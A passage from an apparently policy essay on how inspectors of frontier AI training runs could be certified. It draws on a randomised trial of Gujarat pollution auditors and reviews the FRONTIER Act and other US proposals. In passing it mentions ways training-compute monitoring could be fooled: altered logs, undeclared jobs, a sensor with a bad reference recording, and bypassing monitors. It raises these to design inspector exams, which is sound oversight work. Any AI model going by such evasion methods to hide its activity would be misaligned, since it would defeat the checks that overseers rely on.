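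The eight-kilogram figure for plutonium is based on the physics of a bomb, so the IAEA has been able to keep it for decades. But the compute needed for a given ability falls as training methods improve, so an amount of unaccounted-for compute that was harmless one year might be enough to train a dangerous model a few years later.

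## Who could certify inspectors, and what trials of auditors show

A regulator that relies on logs also relies on the people who check them. The best evidence on what makes auditors report honestly comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The auditors already held government certificates, but many of their reports were false.

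### Certified auditors with false readings

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. A team of four visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gas, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

Audit team members needed degrees in relevant subjects, and the board recertified each team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Despite these apparently strict safeguards, the low prices of audits suggested that many auditors were skipping the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant,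 the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the board changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
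3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare ordinary audits with independent measurements.

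For particles in chimney gas, auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, but the share in the back-checks was 41%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have invented figures that were legal but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

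Some Gujarat audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported far more violations under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones. The auditors changed their behaviour when their incentives changed. Certifying inspectors by examination may therefore not be enough, because an examination can only select people.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was in waste water, and nearly all of it was at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the board's penalties, which were severe mainly for the worst polluters. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the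 limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit.

The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The trial also tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They expected each change to be weak by itself, because a plant that could choose its auditor would still look for a lenient one, and an auditor paid more without any checks could simply keep the money.

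### From hundreds of plants to a handful of developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, but very few organisations can assess a frontier AI developer, and METR already works with most of the leading American ones. Random assignment from a pool of three or four assessors would do little to separate developers and assessors that already work together, especially after a regulator excluded assessors with conflicts of interest.

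Frequent rotation would also waste knowledge, because an AI assessor may need months to learn how a company trains its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they have to put effort into learning a client's affairs. The regulator could choose the assessor and keep it in place for perhaps three years. The developer could no longer choose an assessor for its leniency, but the assessor would have more time to grow friendly with the company.

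Back-checks work less well when there are few reports to check. If a Gujarat team audited 15 plants and each audit had a 20% chance of a back-check, the team had a 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%, chance of at least one. At the same rate, an AI assessor that wrote two reports a year would face only a 36% chance. A regulator could address this by checking part of every report. If an assessor had confirmed 200 job records, of which 20 were false, a second team that re-examined 20 records at random would have an almost 90% chance of finding at least one false record.

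A back-check also needs something to measure again. A factory's waste water is probably much the same ten days later, but a finished training run leaves only the records and checkpoints that somebody kept. Checking an inspector's compute figures would therefore depend on tamper-evident logs. Checking an inspector's opinion that a model's safeguards are adequate would be harder still, because no instrument can measure adequacy. Paying inspectors for accuracy might suit work on compute figures, but it would be a poor way to reward judgments about safeguards.

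A small market may help, since Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, even when their clients choose and pay them. But they add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator. Price is also a useful signal, so an AI regulator could ask what each assessor charged and compare it with the cost of the staff and computing needed for the required tests.

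### Four ways to certify an inspector

Several kinds of organisation could decide who is fit to inspect a training run. The table compares the usual arrangements.

| Model | Who examines competence | Who pays | Who can revoke | What protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government employees | The agency that hires them | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The agency | Security clearances, and criminal penalties for leaks |
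| Private bodies with a government licence | The licensing agency | Usually the developer | The licensing agency | Licence conditions, contracts, and security rules at the developer's site |
| Accreditation under an international standard | A national accreditation body | The inspecting organisation pays for accreditation, and usually the developer pays for inspection | The accreditation body | Binding confidentiality commitments, which the accreditation body reviews |
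| Professional self-regulation | A professional association | Members pay dues, and the developer pays for inspection | The association | A code of conduct, with expulsion as the main sanction |

Government inspectors do not depend on a developer for their next contract, and they can see classified information about threats. But they are hard to hire because developers can pay far more than a public agency. Official status also does not guarantee independence, as the fee-paid steamboat inspectors of 1838 showed.

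An agency that licenses inspectors needs fewer experts than one that does the inspections itself, but it needs enough to recognise a bad applicant. It can license organisations, individuals or both. Individual certificates, like the commissions of American boiler inspectors, would suit AI inspection because an organisation could lose its few experts soon after being licensed.

Accreditation bodies assess inspection organisations against an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 17020. They review an organisation's procedures and watch its inspectors at work. Accreditation bodies in many countries recognise one another's decisions, which could spare a developer several inspections of the same cluster. But the standard allows different degrees of independence, and one category covers inspection departments that serve only their parent company, so a law that merely required "accredited inspection"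 might let a developer inspect itself. The standard also applies to every industry, so someone would still have to write the technical methods for AI.

Self-regulation needs no new law, and the people who know the methods best would set the examination. Discipline would be its weakness, because in a field this small members would be judging colleagues and possible future employers. An expelled member could also keep working unless the law made membership compulsory. American auditors of public companies largely policed one another until the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Congress then gave a private non-profit corporation the power to investigate misconduct, impose fines and decide who may audit these companies. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not make them rotate auditors, although three former heads of the securities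 regulator supported compulsory rotation.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), uses government licences. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

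The U.S. House of Representatives bill *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sets heavier duties for two groups, defined by their finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

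Every year, a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor would need demonstrated competence but not a licence. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the audit's result.

A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only internally. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, making it harder for the developer to negotiate changes before officials saw the report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order a halt to the model's development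 or use.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would keep up with the technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Within 180 days of the law's enactment, the Under Secretary would have to write detailed rules on conflicts of interest, including disclosure of verifiers' funding and regular checks on their staff and leaders.

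Verifiers would lose their licences if they stopped being independent, if they seriously departed from their plans, or if new technology made their methods obsolete. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. This removes the financial pressure under which Hartford's boiler inspectors worked. Without the protection, most organisations might refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them.

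Developers could impose security rules on both annual auditors and licensed verifiers. They could require an auditor to read documents on the premises and take no copies. Restrictions on a verifier would have to be narrower, and the verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. The public would get a redacted version of the assessment, and officials could see the unredacted version on request.

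The bill adopts only part of the Gujarat package. The developer would choose its verifier and, unless the regulations provided otherwise, pay it. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This could serve as a back-check, but the bill does not make such assessments random or routine. It also gives verifiers access to records and systems but does not require developers to keep any particular hardware log, so a verifier checking training compute would have to work with whatever records the developer had chosen to keep.

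The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and independence, and any barriers to new entrants. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the targets of that clause.

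As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees, but no hearing or vote. In mid-October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections.

### Government review, registration and the accord

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, prefers government reviewers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* quotes his argument that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace officials. He and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before releasing it, along with information about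 its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30 days.

A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed agency would therefore delay companies by two months at most, but it might let a dangerous model through unexamined. The review would come after training, so it would do little about risks that arise during training or internal use.

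Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would require less of evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the findings, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as an early, private draft.

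Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred some of its provisions to the FRONTIER Act's, including continuous employment of auditors and better access to information. But he considered licensing the bare minimum. In comments reproduced by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Auditors in Gujarat's old market competed in much this way even though they had certificates, so a licence might not prevent the same competition if developers still chose their auditors.

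Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company was still working on requirements for evaluators and on ways to prevent "evaluator shopping". In the same statement, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators.

The voluntary White House accord leaves the question of qualifications more open than either bill. Besides hiring an external auditor in December, each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The reported milestones include no qualifications for the auditor and no procedure for removing one, so a signatory could meet the December milestone with an auditor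 that had never examined a training cluster. Companies that sell audits have a commercial interest in pointing this out, because strict qualifications could shut out cheaper rivals.

### Too few verifiers, or too many lenient ones

Licensing could make the shortage of assessors worse. The newsletter amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. Established companies could survive the wait, but a new one might run out of money. It credits the FRONTIER Act's sponsors with anticipating part of the problem through the size thresholds and yearly market review.

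The bill contains other protections against a bottleneck. The duty to hire a licensed verifier would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a client. Developers would not need a verifier's approval before they trained or released a model. Specialist organisations could also work as subcontractors without their own licences. A company that grew past the threshold after the system started would still be at risk, because it would have only 90 days to hire a verifier and the few that existed might already be busy with its larger competitors.

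Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the licensed-verifier model, expects competition to solve the supply problem. It argues that rival verifiers would improve their methods faster than a legislature could update a law, and that the threat of losing a licence would keep them honest. It also wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

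Competition could improve methods, but Gujarat's dozens of auditors competed by being cheap and lenient. More verifiers would reduce waiting times but also make it easier for developers to find a lenient one. A regulator that assigned verifiers to developers could encourage new entrants without giving them a reason to be lenient. Paying verifiers from a central fund would also help, for instance one financed by a levy on developers in proportion to their training compute.

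None of these proposals can draw on a large, established profession of AI inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines a regulatory proposal from OpenAI, found that most of what the proposed system needs, including assessor institutions, did not yet exist. Whoever certifies inspectors would therefore also have to help develop the skills inspectors need.

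### What an inspector of training runs would need to know

The American bills deal mainly with judging risks and safeguards. Inspecting a training run requires different knowledge, and few people would have all of it. Gujarat required each audit team to combine expertise in engineering, chemistry and biology. An AI inspection team could similarly combine specialists in computing hardware, model training, security and investigation, with a separate examination for each role.

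The hardware specialist would have to trace a cluster's power and network connections, match chips to an inventory, and install and test sensors. The training specialist would have to estimate compute from scheduling records, recognise reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and decide whether a re-run segment differed from the original because of rounding or a false transcript. The security specialist would check cryptographic commitments and look for ways to bypass the monitoring. The investigator would interview staff and preserve evidence. All of them would need enough statistics to choose a sample and interpret an alarm.

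A written exam could test the calculations. Candidates might have to work out the training compute from chip-hours, a utilisation figure based on the 8-bit peak speed, and a data sheet that lists several speeds. They might also have to use a sensor's false-alarm rate to work out how many alarms an inspector should expect from 10,000 GPUs.

Most of the job is practical, however, so the main examination should use a small test cluster. Examiners could plant faults such as an undeclared job, an altered log, a missing chip, or a sensor with a bad reference recording like the one that silenced Kimpson's monitor. Some records should contain no faults, so that candidates can't pass by objecting to everything. An eight-GPU server would cost about $380 a day at two dollars per GPU-hour. Testing candidates on traffic between servers would require a larger cluster, which developers or cloud companies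 could lend.

A test with more planted faults is better at telling good inspectors from weak ones. Suppose a good inspector finds 95% of faults and a weak one finds 70%. If candidates had to find nine of ten faults, 91% of good inspectors would pass, but so would 15% of weak ones. If they had to find 18 of 20, 92% of good inspectors and 4% of weak ones would pass. Examiners would have to change the faults regularly, because in such a small field past candidates would soon describe them to new ones.

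Candidates who passed could then complete several supervised inspections before leading one. Certificates should expire quickly, perhaps after two years, because someone who learned to inspect pre-training in 2024 might overlook most of the compute in a run dominated by reinforcement learning. Back-checks of real inspections would show whether the examination selected people who found faults in practice.

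Recruiting people without conflicts of interest may be harder than testing them. Many people who understand large clusters have worked for a developer, chip maker or cloud company, and may still own its shares or hope to return. A certifying body could require inspectors to sell their shares and to wait a year or two before inspecting a former employer or joining a company they had inspected. Longer waiting periods would protect independence better but leave fewer candidates, so the body would probably have to pay inspectors well and train some from other fields, such as financial auditing, data-centre engineering and nuclear safeguards.
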